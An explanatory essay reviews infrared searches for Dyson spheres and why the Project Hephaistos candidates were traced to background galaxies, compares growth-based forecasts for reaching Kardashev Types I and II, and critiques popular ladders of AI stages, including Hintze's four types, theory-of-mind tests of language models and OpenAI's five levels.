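Carrigan's 2009 search used data from IRAS, an earlier infrared satellite that had also recorded rough spectra, so he could check whether a source radiated like a plain warm object at 100 to 600 kelvins. He studied about 11,000 sources. Griffith and colleagues report that most of the better candidates were typical dusty objects, such as newly forming stars and old stars shedding their outer layers. A few weak candidates remained. One had an almost featureless spectrum at 376 kelvins, but Carrigan thought it was probably a distant red giant. Jugaku and Nishimura searched 365 Sun-like stars and another 180 stars within about 80 light years and found no nearly complete Dyson sphere.

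These searches were mostly suited to complete or nearly complete spheres. Suazo and colleagues looked for partial ones, combining WISE data with near-infrared measurements from the 2MASS survey and distances from the European satellite Gaia. They compared each star with 220,745 models of stars surrounded by Dyson spheres, with the spheres at 100 to 700 kelvins and covering at least 10% of the star. Then they removed everything that looked natural or unreliable.

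| Stage of the search | Stars left |
|---|---|
| In all three catalogues and within about 1,000 light years | about 5,000,000 |
| Detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Close match to a Dyson sphere model | 11,243 |
| Not in a nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, variability or unreliable data | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at 12 and 22 micrometres | 368 |
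| No visible problem in the images | 7 |

At the last step, the team rejected 328 of the 368 stars because another object's light overlapped with theirs.

The seven remaining candidates, A to G, are all M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars. Candidate D's light fitted a model in which a structure at 178 kelvins covers about 16% of the star. Even if that structure were real, its builders would fall just short of Type 2.0. The star gives off at most about 3% of the Sun's power, so they would have at most 2 × 10²⁴ watts and score about 1.8.

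### What happened to the seven candidates

WISE's images blur a point of light over about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and about 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy almost directly behind a star merges with it. Soon after the announcement, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) raised this problem and reported radio sources within about 5 arcseconds of candidates A, B and G. M dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves, but many distant galaxies do. It suggested that these were hot dust-obscured galaxies, in which thick dust surrounds a giant black hole that is drawing in matter. Such galaxies are bright at 12 and 22 micrometres but faint at shorter wavelengths, so together with a foreground star they look much like a partial Dyson sphere.

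Sharper radio images confirmed that the source near G is a background galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then examined the other six candidates and three later additions (H, I and J). They compared each star's precise position with the centre of its infrared emission and searched deeper images for neighbours. They found significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. D and I showed no obvious signs of contamination.

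The infrared light could also have come from dust around young stars. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that all ten stars look like ordinary mature M dwarfs, and the spectra they took showed no convincing signs of youth. This made dust around the stars less likely but left the infrared light unexplained.

The James Webb Space Telescope, whose images are much sharper than those of WISE, observed two of the candidates, D and E, in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report in *Project Hephaistos* that a galaxy appears about 1 arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere at the estimated temperature would be so close to its star that even Webb would see the two as a single point, but in each case the infrared light came from a separate object whose spectrum showed that it was far outside our galaxy. For D, the star supplies about 80% of the combined light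 at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2% at 15 micrometres. Neither star shows any clear infrared excess of its own.

Suazo and colleagues expected chance alignments to affect only a few of their candidates. They estimated that a suitable galaxy would lie within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star about 12 times in a million. They applied this rate to roughly 200,000 stars, which gives two or three cases. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been included only because a background galaxy had made them bright enough for WISE to detect. The original calculation did not account for this selection effect. Applying the same rate to all five million stars gives about 60 cases, though that figure is too high because later checks would have removed many of them.

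The remaining candidates have not been ruled out so firmly. Candidate I is the only one with no reported sign of a background galaxy. This is weak evidence for a Dyson sphere, because candidate D had also shown no sign of a background galaxy before the Webb observations.

### What the searches leave open

Some of the five million stars could still have Dyson spheres, even though none of these candidates has been confirmed. The search dropped most of the stars at the first step because WISE had not detected them at both wavelengths. It also excluded variable stars, although a swarm with very large parts could make its star flicker. It could also have rejected a real Dyson sphere as a blend if a galaxy lay behind it.

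In an earlier study of more than 100 million stars, Suazo and colleagues estimated that, in the most favourable case, at most about one star in 100,000 could have a partial Dyson sphere. The limit is weaker for other distances, temperatures and degrees of coverage. The true number may be zero, since dust and overlapping objects also produce infrared excesses.

Searches also see only what exists at the time the light leaves the star. It is tempting to think that a Dyson sphere would outlast its builders, but Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, argues that most would not. A solid shell is thought to be impractical, so a Dyson sphere would probably be a swarm of separate objects in orbit. If nobody steers them, they start to collide. For a thick swarm with randomly arranged orbits, the typical time before an object is hit is roughly

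t ≈ T / (2πF)

where T is the time an object takes to orbit the star and F is the fraction of the star that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is about two months. The destruction is faster still, because every collision produces fragments that cause more collisions. By Lacki's estimate, the cascade would take a little over two days. Around a small M dwarf, where a swarm receiving the same amount of light would have to be much closer in, it would take less than ten minutes.

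Even if builders chose orbits that don't cross, the gravity of planets or companion stars could make the orbits cross within some millions of years, and pressure from starlight can also disturb them. Sparse swarms last longer. A swarm of about 340 planet-sized objects at the Earth's distance from the Sun, enough for one to pass in front of the Sun as seen from any direction, would typically go about a million years before an object is hit. That is still very short compared with the life of a star. If Lacki is right, we can learn little from an empty survey about civilisations that built Dyson spheres and later disappeared.

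According to *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Ivanov and colleagues objected in 2020 that these searches can detect only civilisations that share our "more-is-better" attitude to energy. Advanced civilisations might therefore exist but go undetected because they don't share this attitude.

Ćirković's defence of the scale applies here too, since a search needs a target that a telescope could detect. Kardashev's upper types provide one, because a given power and temperature imply a particular brightness at particular wavelengths. This is a good reason to look for waste heat, but it doesn't resolve Ivanov and colleagues' point about what can be concluded from finding none. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) recommend searching for anomalies of any kind, which would depend less on guesses about what other civilisations want.

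They also repeat an old rule of the field, that a search should produce something interesting even if it finds no aliens. The Ĝ survey found a large, previously unknown infrared nebula around the star 48 Librae. Zackrisson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could use stars like D and E as reference points to sharpen ground-based images of the galaxies behind them.

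## Dates for reaching Type I and Type II

A forecast based on Kardashev's scale requires humanity's present power use and an assumption about how it will grow. The calculation is then the same as for compound interest.

### Kardashev's 3,200 years

Kardashev assumed in 1964 that humanity's energy use would grow by 1% a year. Power that starts at P₀ watts and grows at a yearly rate r reaches P watts after

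t = ln(P / P₀) / ln(1 + r)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. He started from 4 × 10¹² watts and put Type II at 4 × 10²⁶, which is 10¹⁴ times as much. That gives 32.24 / 0.00995, or about 3,240 years, and Kardashev wrote 3,200. Type III needs 10²⁵ times the starting power, which takes about 5,785 years, and he wrote 5,800. Put another way, power that grows by 1% a year doubles every 70 years, and it takes between 46 and 47 doublings to get from humanity in 1964 to the Sun.

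He gave no date for Type I because, by his definition, humanity was already there.

Kardashev meant the 1% growth rate to be cautious. As Gurovich points out in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, the 1964 paper also cites a projection of 3–4% a year for the following sixty years, based on a 1948 book by Putnam. Starting from 4 × 10¹² watts in 1964, humanity would have reached 7.3 × 10¹² watts by 2024 at 1% growth, 2.4 × 10¹³ at 3% and 4.2 × 10¹³ at 4%. The actual figure was about 2.0 × 10¹³, much closer to the result for 3% than for 1%.

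In 1975, Sebastian von Hoerner assumed that energy use would grow by 7% a year. According to *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2024), the data of the time supported that rate, but growth has since slowed to around 2%. Had energy use grown by 7% a year from Kardashev's starting figure, it would have been more than eleven times its actual level by 2024, and humanity would reach Type I in about 2080.

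### The same sum for Type I

Humanity used about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts in 2025 and would need roughly 526 times as much to reach Sagan's Type I threshold of 10¹⁶ watts. The table shows when humanity would reach that threshold, the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth (the more popular definition of Type I), and the Sun's whole output (Type II) under four assumptions.

| Assumed growth | Type I (10¹⁶ watts) | Type I (all sunlight reaching Earth) | Type II (the Sun's output) |
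|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | about 2270 | about 2380 | about 3220 |
| 2% a year | about 2340 | about 2485 | about 3570 |
| 1% a year | about 2655 | about 2940 | about 5100 |
| 2.44 × 10¹¹ watts a year | in about 41,000 years | in about 700,000 years | in about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years |

The last row uses a straight line that Gurovich fitted to the energy record, so it adds the same number of watts every year instead of the same percentage. That amount was about 5% of world energy use in 1965 but is 1.3% now, and the percentage keeps shrinking as the total grows.

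The starting value has little effect on the projected date. Gurovich uses a data series that gives 2.02 × 10¹³ watts for 2024, about 6% more than the figure used here, which shifts the date by only three years at 2% growth. The threshold matters more, since each doubling of it adds 35 years at 2% growth and 70 years at 1%. The date depends most, by far, on whether power use is assumed to grow by a percentage or by a fixed amount each year.

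### Published dates

Gray's date for Type I is 2654, almost exactly what 1% growth gives. Gray offered the date as a projection of where a rate of growth leads if it continues, not as a prediction that it will continue.

Zhang and colleagues' *2060* tries to forecast energy use without assuming a fixed growth rate. They trained a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, on economic, population and climate data from 66 countries. They then gave the model other organisations' forecasts of the same quantities for 42 countries and scaled the result up to the whole world. The estimate for 2060 was 928–940 exajoules, which would put humanity at Type 0.7474.

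That range covers only different climate pathways, so it greatly understates the real uncertainty. To scale up their result, Zhang and colleagues also had to estimate the 42 countries' share of world energy use, and their estimate for about 2045 was already uncertain by 50%. The result also depends heavily on the GDP forecast, because GDP had 6.4 times as much influence in the model as population, the next most important factor.

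Energy use in their forecast rises in nearly a straight line. They conclude that humanity may take millennia to reach Type I on its present course. If the line continued, reaching Type I would take more than 36,000 years. They also tested a scenario in which nuclear fusion arrives around 2060 and changes the economy as much as the last industrial revolution did. In that scenario, humanity's rating in 2100 is 0.7719 instead of 0.7534, which means about 50% more power but is still far from Type I.

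In an earlier forecast, from 2022, Jiang and colleagues extended the trend in K itself and reached Type I in the mid-24th century. Since K is a logarithm, a straight line in K means that energy use grows by a constant percentage, here about 1.9% a year. Zhang and colleagues objected that the historical curve of K is flattening.

Vidal and colleagues assumed that energy use would keep growing at its average rate since 1975 and estimated that humanity would reach Type I in about 2500. Their version of the K formula sets Type II at exactly the Sun's output, which raises the Type I threshold from 10¹⁶ to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts. Their date implies growth of about 1.6% a year, and at that rate the higher threshold delays Type I by about 85 years.

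The earliest date comes from Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*. They expect Type I in about 2271 and, on optimistic assumptions, Type II between 3200 and 3500. They modelled renewables, which grow by about 4% a year in their fit, separately from nuclear energy, for which they tried growth rates of 1.04% and 1.57%. With the higher nuclear rate, their simulation reached 10¹⁶ watts in about 2636 but 2.03 × 10¹⁷ watts in 2271. These dates can't both be right, because a growing total has to pass the lower threshold first. Jiang and Das attribute the earlier date to a higher growth rate, but their table gives 1.57% for both cases. Their published formula doesn't produce either date. At its central values, renewables alone pass the lower threshold in about 2256 and the higher one in about 2331. For Type II, they concede they have no comprehensive theoretical basis for a projection.

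Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, fitted growth of 1.5% a year to about two centuries of data on energy use. On their curve, energy use matches the sunlight arriving at Earth in about 2600, the Sun's output in about 4100 and the Galaxy's in about 5600. They also make an unusually strong claim about order, that climbing the scale is "not optional or cultural" but the course that thermodynamics sets for any long-lived technological civilisation.

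Their evidence is an experiment with silver flakes suspended in alcohol. They applied a voltage to two samples connected in parallel, and in most runs the flakes in one sample formed a conducting chain. The chain then carried nearly all the current, which left too little voltage for a second chain to form in the other sample. This shows competition in an electrical circuit, but it is weak evidence about the growth of civilisations. Their dates are also inconsistent. In the text, they expect Type I within 200–500 years and Type II 3,000–10,000 years later, but on their graph Type I is more than 570 years away and Type II follows after 1,500.

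Gray's paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *2060* and the review by Vidal and colleagues are preprints, which researchers can post before peer review. The papers by Gurovich, Jiang and Das, and Han and colleagues are also preprints.

### What sixty years of data can settle

Gurovich tested the growth assumption by comparing three curves with 60 annual figures for world energy from 1965 to 2024. Average power rose from 4.95 × 10¹² to 20.16 × 10¹² watts over that period.

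Kardashev's 1% growth curve fits the data badly, with a sum of squared errors more than 100 times that of a straight line. An exponential curve with an unconstrained growth rate fits best at 2.01% a year (95% interval: 1.94% to 2.08%). The straight line rises by 2.44 × 10¹¹ watts a year. The unconstrained exponential and the straight line each account for 98.7% of the variation in the data.

To choose between these two, Gurovich used a statistic called WAIC, which estimates how well a fitted curve would predict new data of the same kind. The straight line came out ahead by 5.5 points, but the standard error of that difference was about 18, so the data can't tell the two curves apart. They won't look alike forever. From the 2025 level, 2% growth leads to 3.8 × 10¹³ watts in 2060, and the straight line to 2.8 × 10¹³. (Zhang and colleagues' forecast for that year is about 3.0 × 10¹³, much closer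 to the line.)

The interval around 2.01% is also too narrow. The calculation treats each year as independent, but years of fast growth tend to follow one another, so the sixty figures contain less information than sixty independent ones would. Gurovich acknowledges this problem, which doesn't justify the 1% rate.

The data rule out growth of 1% a year over these six decades, but exponential growth of 2% fits them as well as anything else Gurovich tried. The preprint's subtitle, "Statistical Falsification of Exponential Energy Growth", is therefore too strong. Gurovich also calls the observed growth "sub-exponential" and concludes from this that Type II is out of reach. The failure of the 1% rate doesn't support that conclusion, because energy use grew faster than Kardashev assumed. According to Gurovich's own table, humanity would reach Type II in the year 3547 at 2.01% a year, well over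 a thousand years earlier than at 1%.

Gurovich also objects that a curve that always rises can't reproduce the falls in world energy use in years such as 2009 and 2020. A rising straight line can't reproduce them either. Both curves describe a trend, and a few years of decline don't refute it.

The straight line puts Type II about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years away, more than 100,000 times the present age of the universe and long after the Sun will have died. Gurovich considers this result absurd and counts it against the line, using the name "Kardashev's Conundrum" for the lack of any well-fitting curve that gives a sensible date. Gurovich proposes ranking civilisations by power divided by the computing done on the Bitcoin network, instead of by power alone. But the date is absurd only if humanity must eventually reach Type II. Without that assumption, the line coherently describes a civilisation that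 never gets there.

The remaining argument against Type II is that exponential growth cannot last. Gurovich supports this claim with other researchers' physical arguments, which rely little on sixty years of energy data.

### Waste heat and the luminosity limit

The most concrete of these arguments is about heat. Earth has to radiate the heat from energy use into space, and it can only radiate more by getting warmer. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Astrobiology*, Balbi and Lingam estimated that if energy use kept growing by 1% a year from today, Earth would become uninhabitable in about 1,000 years.

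The limit comes so soon because humanity's power use, growing at 1% a year, would reach about 4 × 10¹⁷ watts after 1,000 years, more than twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 2% growth, it would reach that level in about 500 years.

Even Type I energy use would warm the Earth considerably. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so an extra 10¹⁶ watts of heat from a source such as fusion would add 8%. By a simple radiation balance, that would warm the planet by about 5 °C, before further effects such as melting ice. On the popular definition of Type I, the extra heat would exceed all the sunlight Earth now absorbs. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight they collect anyway.

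This is a good argument against growing on Earth until we reach Type II, but a weaker one against Dyson spheres, which would release their heat in space. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis suggest that overheating might drive a civilisation to spread out so that it could shed heat more easily. Han and colleagues propose moving energy-intensive work off the planet. Gurovich accepts that expansion into space might allow exponential growth to resume.

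Gurovich also relies on the "luminosity limit", an idea from the same paper by Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Acta Astronautica*. They read Kardashev's types as ceilings. Each type marks the most energy that a civilisation could draw from starlight within a given region, whether that is a planet, a planetary system or a galaxy. Some useful energy is always lost in conversion, so a civilisation that lives on starlight will always stay below the ceiling. (They also speculate that one could exceed it by feeding on the matter of stars instead of their light.)

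Type 2.0 on the decimal scale is 10²⁶ watts, or about 26% of the Sun's output. A Dyson swarm could therefore reach Type II even if it missed or wasted most of the Sun's light.

### Ten possible futures

All the dated forecasts assume that energy use keeps growing. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024), the first paper in the same series, covers other possible futures over the next 1,000 years. It appeared in *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, also a peer-reviewed journal.

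The researchers began by listing a few broad options for the future economy, political system and society, such as scarcity or abundance, and rule by one, few, all or none. This gave 16 combinations, of which they judged three consistent. They did the same for technology and kept 11 of 360 combinations. A language model drafted arguments for and against each pairing, and the researchers reviewed the results and corrected its mistakes. They then combined the two sets and merged similar cases, leaving ten scenarios.

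Energy use keeps growing in four of the ten. Three have stabilized without growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, and one alternates between growth and collapse. The table lists five of the ten, with the average growth rate and Kardashev index calculated from their energy use.

| Scenario | Energy use compared with today | Average growth per year | K after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
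| Living with the Land | 0.05 times | −0.30% | 0.60 |
| Golden Age | 1.3 times | 0.03% | 0.74 |
| Transhumanism | 5 times | 0.16% | 0.80 |
| Sword of Damocles | 33 times | 0.35% | 0.88 |
| Deus Ex Machina | about 17,000 times | 0.98% | 1.15 |

Deus Ex Machina is the only one of the ten to come close to Kardashev's 1% or to reach Type I. In Golden Age, people use resources from Venus to Neptune but only a third more energy than today. A civilisation could therefore spread through its planetary system without moving far up the scale, although many later writers have assumed that the two happen together.

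The one-in-ten figure is not a probability, because a different set of starting options would have produced a different list of scenarios. Haqq-Misra and colleagues also stress that they do not regard any of the scenarios as a prediction or as more likely than the others. The scenarios do show that a thousand years of steady growth is one possibility among several, so anyone who assumes it needs to argue for it.

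### Why the dates disagree

The published dates for Type I differ by almost 400 years, and two choices account for nearly all of the difference. The table shows the threshold used for each date and the constant growth rate that would take humanity from its 2025 level to that threshold by then.

| Forecast | Type I date | Threshold in watts | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Das | 2271 | 2.03 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8% |
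| Jiang and colleagues, 2022 | mid-24th century | 10¹⁶ | 1.9% |
| Vidal and colleagues | about 2500 | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6% |
| Han and colleagues | about 2600 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6% |
| Gray | 2654 | 10¹⁶ | 1.0% |

Vidal et al. and Han et al. assume almost the same growth, but their dates differ by a century because they define Type I differently. Jiang and Das's forecast requires almost 250 years of growth well above the 2.43% average that Zhang et al. give for 1965–2020.

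Jiang and Das also point out that 2271 is close to earlier forecasts of 2333 to 2404. This is weak support, because forecasts that assume steady percentage growth at similar rates will give similar dates whether or not the assumption is true. The agreement also doesn't reflect the largest uncertainty, since the straight line fits the same sixty years equally well but puts Type I about 41,000 years away.

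A better fit to past data would not solve this problem. The forecasts for Type I extend a record of decades, or at most about two centuries, by 250 to 600 years, and those for Type II extend it by well over a thousand. Over such periods, the result depends on whether growth slows. We can't determine that from the past record or from the scale, since the scale only sets the power required for each type. The forecast that people can check soonest is Zhang and colleagues' figure for 2060, but it is a forecast of world energy use, and its accuracy doesn't depend on Kardashev's types.

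## Ladders of AI stages: narrow to superintelligent, four types, and OpenAI's five levels

Kardashev's types are based on a physical quantity, power in watts, even if the dates people derive from it are shaky. The popular ladders of AI stages instead define each level with a short description, and people usually place a system on them by judgement.

### Narrow, general, superintelligent

The most familiar ladder has three levels, which nobody designed as a set. Narrow AI does one kind of task, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is more capable than both.

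The top level, superintelligence, comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom didn't count them as intellects, and they do much worse than one person at many things, such as holding a conversation.

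In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls how the middle level got its name. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book and wanted a less controversial title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". A few years later they learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in 1997. When Legg made the suggestion, the futurist Ray Kurzweil was contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI". Goertzel disliked "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about machines having minds. He also thought its usual opposite, "weak AI", was unfair to a program like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

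Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general and that some are just more general than others. This is a problem for a ladder that includes AGI as a stage, because the stage needs a cut-off and the term "AGI" doesn't define one.

*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), an essay on the blog Wait But Why, introduced a mass readership to narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as successive stages. It presented each advance in narrow AI as a step toward the other two. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, guessed that the essay and its sequel were already among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's 2006 book.

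Muehlhauser, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed with Urban in general but not about the path from narrow AI to superintelligence. He thought that many narrow methods, probably most, turn out to be dead ends and that other methods replace them. Urban had written that most models for getting to AGI involve an AI improving itself, but Muehlhauser expected self-improvement to matter mainly after AGI, with human engineers doing most of the work until then. He also said that only a minority of specialists thought the last step, from AGI to superintelligence, would be very fast.

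Bostrom belonged to that minority. He argued that AIs at human level would help to build better AIs, which would in turn help to build even better ones. Even without better software, he wrote, hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would soon produce an AI with human abilities that thought many times faster than a human. He called this "weak superintelligence", but it doesn't clearly meet his own definition, since a fast mind of ordinary ability may not be much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. He also argued that once one AI has mastered a field, others can copy its program, whereas every human expert has to train from scratch. This argument better supports superintelligence as he defined it.

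AI may also spend no time at the middle level. Suppose a system far exceeds people in mathematics and programming but can't plan a week's work. When it learns to plan as well as a person, it will qualify as AGI, but it will already be superhuman in much else.

### How Bostrom got his dates

Bostrom based his dates for the ladder on estimates of computing power. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry signals around 100 times a second. At 5 bits per signal, that comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he treated as an upper limit. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by calculating the computing needed to do what the retina does and scaling up to the whole brain.

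The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about 6 doublings short of Moravec's figure and 16 short of the upper limit. With a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit between 2015 and 2024. He also made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012. He based his case for superintelligence within the first third of the century on these estimates.

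The first hardware date proved accurate. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L was running at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Bostrom noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, so reaching the lower estimate of the computing power required had not been enough. In 2008 he said he had only meant to outline the case for an early date, and that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% probability by 2033.

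### Where the three levels put ChatGPT

Urban used the music service Pandora as an example of narrow AI. It can recommend songs, he told Knowledge at Wharton, but "if you ask it for dating advice, it will look at you blankly". ChatGPT can do both, but IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* still classifies it as narrow AI, on the grounds that its single task is text-based chat.

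Almost anything can be called narrow if its task is described broadly enough. A lawyer who works by email, for example, could be said to have the single task of text-based chat. IBM regards narrow AI as the only kind that exists today. That puts Deep Blue, which plays chess, on the same level as ChatGPT, which can write a contract or correct a program, so the ladder is of little use for tracking progress.

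The underlying problem is that the three levels combine breadth with skill. Deep Blue was extremely good at chess alone, while early chatbots were mediocre at many tasks. Goertzel similarly distinguishes the generality of an intelligence from its degree, and Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI puts breadth and skill on separate axes.

### Hintze's four types

Arend Hintze, who studies AI and evolution at Michigan State University, sorted machines into four types by what they can remember and represent. Robohub republished his article, *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016), from The Conversation.

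| Type | What the machine can do | Hintze's example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Reactive machines | Respond to the present situation without any memory | Deep Blue |
| II. Limited memory | Keep track of recent events for a while | Self-driving cars |
| III. Theory of mind | Understand that others have thoughts and feelings, and adjust to them | None yet |
| IV. Self-awareness | Form a representation of itself and be conscious | None yet |

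Hintze was replying to a White House report that he thought paid too much attention to mainstream machine learning and too little to his own field, which uses methods inspired by evolution. He used the four types to name what machines still lacked. He gave no test for moving from one type to the next and no dates, beyond saying that self-aware machines were probably far off.

IBM later merged Hintze's types with the three-level ladder. It puts reactive and limited-memory machines under narrow AI, theory of mind under AGI, and self-awareness under superintelligence. Nothing in his article supports this arrangement, and the last pairing doesn't hold for people, who are self-aware but not superintelligent. IBM also lists Netflix's recommendation engine as a reactive machine, even though it says that reactive machines have no memory and that the engine works from a customer's viewing history.

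Language models are harder to place. IBM puts ChatGPT in Type II, with some justification. A model can use what was said earlier in a conversation, but it carries none of that into the next one unless its developers add a way to store notes. Hintze's cars are similar, because they monitor the traffic around them but don't add those observations to a library of experience. However, a language model was also trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people think and feel, and this might give it some of the abilities of Type III.

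Psychologists usually test theory of mind with false-belief tasks. In a typical one, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. A child who understands that Anna's beliefs can differ from the facts will say she will look in the drawer. Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, gave 40 such tasks to 11 models. Each task came in eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The older models solved none of the tasks, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

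A model might have learned the pattern of a theory-of-mind test without learning to reason about beliefs. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, checked this by changing small details. In a standard task, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a person who hasn't looked inside will expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, and GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would believe it held chocolate.

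*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) used a wider set of tests and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at noticing when someone had accidentally made a tactless remark. Its answers to follow-up questions suggested that it could often work out what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to an answer. LLaMA2 beat people on the tactless-remark test, apparently because it tended to treat speakers as unaware, whether or not they were.

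Hintze's Type III machine has to adjust its behaviour as well as answer questions about beliefs correctly. *SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing this. In one of its stories, a shopper picks up a closed tin of crisps that have gone mouldy. Most models correctly answered that she was unaware of the mould, but they often failed to predict that she would therefore pay for the tin.

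The newest models in these tests date from 2024, so the failures are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The successes are evidence against the ladder's order. A model with no lasting record of its own experience could already do part of what Hintze reserved for Type III, so a machine doesn't need all the abilities of one type before it gains some from the next. Type IV doesn't have even a disputed test, since Hintze requires consciousness and researchers don't agree on how to detect it in a machine.

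### Ten stages, up to godlike AI

Longer lists add stages above superintelligence. In *What's next in AI (10 stages)*, a LinkedIn article by Igor van Gemert, the ninth stage is "cosmic AI", which might explore and colonise other planets or travel to distant stars. The tenth is "godlike AI", which is supposed to know everything, have unlimited power and be everywhere at once.

Van Gemert describes stages 5 to 10, the upper half of the list, as largely speculative and hypothetical. Later versions of the list tend to omit this caution. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The 10 Stages of Artificial Intelligence* recommends a video that presents the stages and lists only van Gemert's article and a book by Kurzweil as sources. Some versions add dates, with AGI between 2030 and 2050 and cosmic AI in the 22nd or 23rd century, but give no rate of progress from which to calculate them.

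No outsider could confirm that a machine had reached the last stage, because an examiner would need to know everything to check that the machine does. Kardashev's Type III is just as far beyond our experience, but it implies an infrared brightness that a telescope can look for.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI builds the systems that its ladder ranks. Executives presented the ladder at a staff meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to PYMNTS. The table gives the one-line definitions from OpenAI's document, as reprinted in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, and the fuller descriptions from Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving*.

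| Level | One-line definition | Description in the Bloomberg report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can interact with people in conversation |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
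| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Can do the work of an organization |

The executives told staff that OpenAI was on Level 1 but "on the cusp" of Level 2. At the same meeting they demonstrated a research project with GPT-4. A person who knew about the discussion said OpenAI thought the project showed some new skills close to human reasoning. Bloomberg also reported that the levels were a work in progress and that the company would ask employees, investors and its board for comments. OpenAI confirmed this on 23 July in a short post on X and promised to "share more soon". Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) reproduces the post.

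The two columns differ most at Levels 3 and 4. A program that places orders on a stock exchange takes actions, so it meets the one-line definition of Level 3, but it doesn't work for several days on whatever a user asks. The Level 4 definition, "aid in invention", is even easier to meet. In 1976, mathematicians used a computer to check cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, so by that definition a Level 4 system may have existed decades before good chatbots, which are Level 1. Bloomberg's wording excludes both examples, but a news report is an odd source for a scale's thresholds.

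Level 2 at least has a standard, a person with a doctorate and no tools, but its definition doesn't specify the field of the doctorate, which problems count as basic or how often the system must solve them. The field matters because a historian and a chemist would set very different tests. Axios suspected that the AI companies might be "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another", because "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI.

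Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noticed that AGI was missing from the list, even though OpenAI's stated purpose is to build it safely. She wondered whether it belonged at Level 4, Level 5 or an unannounced Level 6, and where superintelligence would go. The Decoder matched AGI with Level 5 because OpenAI's charter defines it as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That is a reasonable guess, but the definitions don't require it, since an AI could do the work of a small organization, such as a bookkeeping firm, long before it could do most jobs.

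### A contract that depended on AGI

The missing definition mattered for OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor at the time. As Goldman explains, Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore gain from announcing AGI, while Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's most valuable technology. Windows Central reported that Microsoft worried about a premature announcement.

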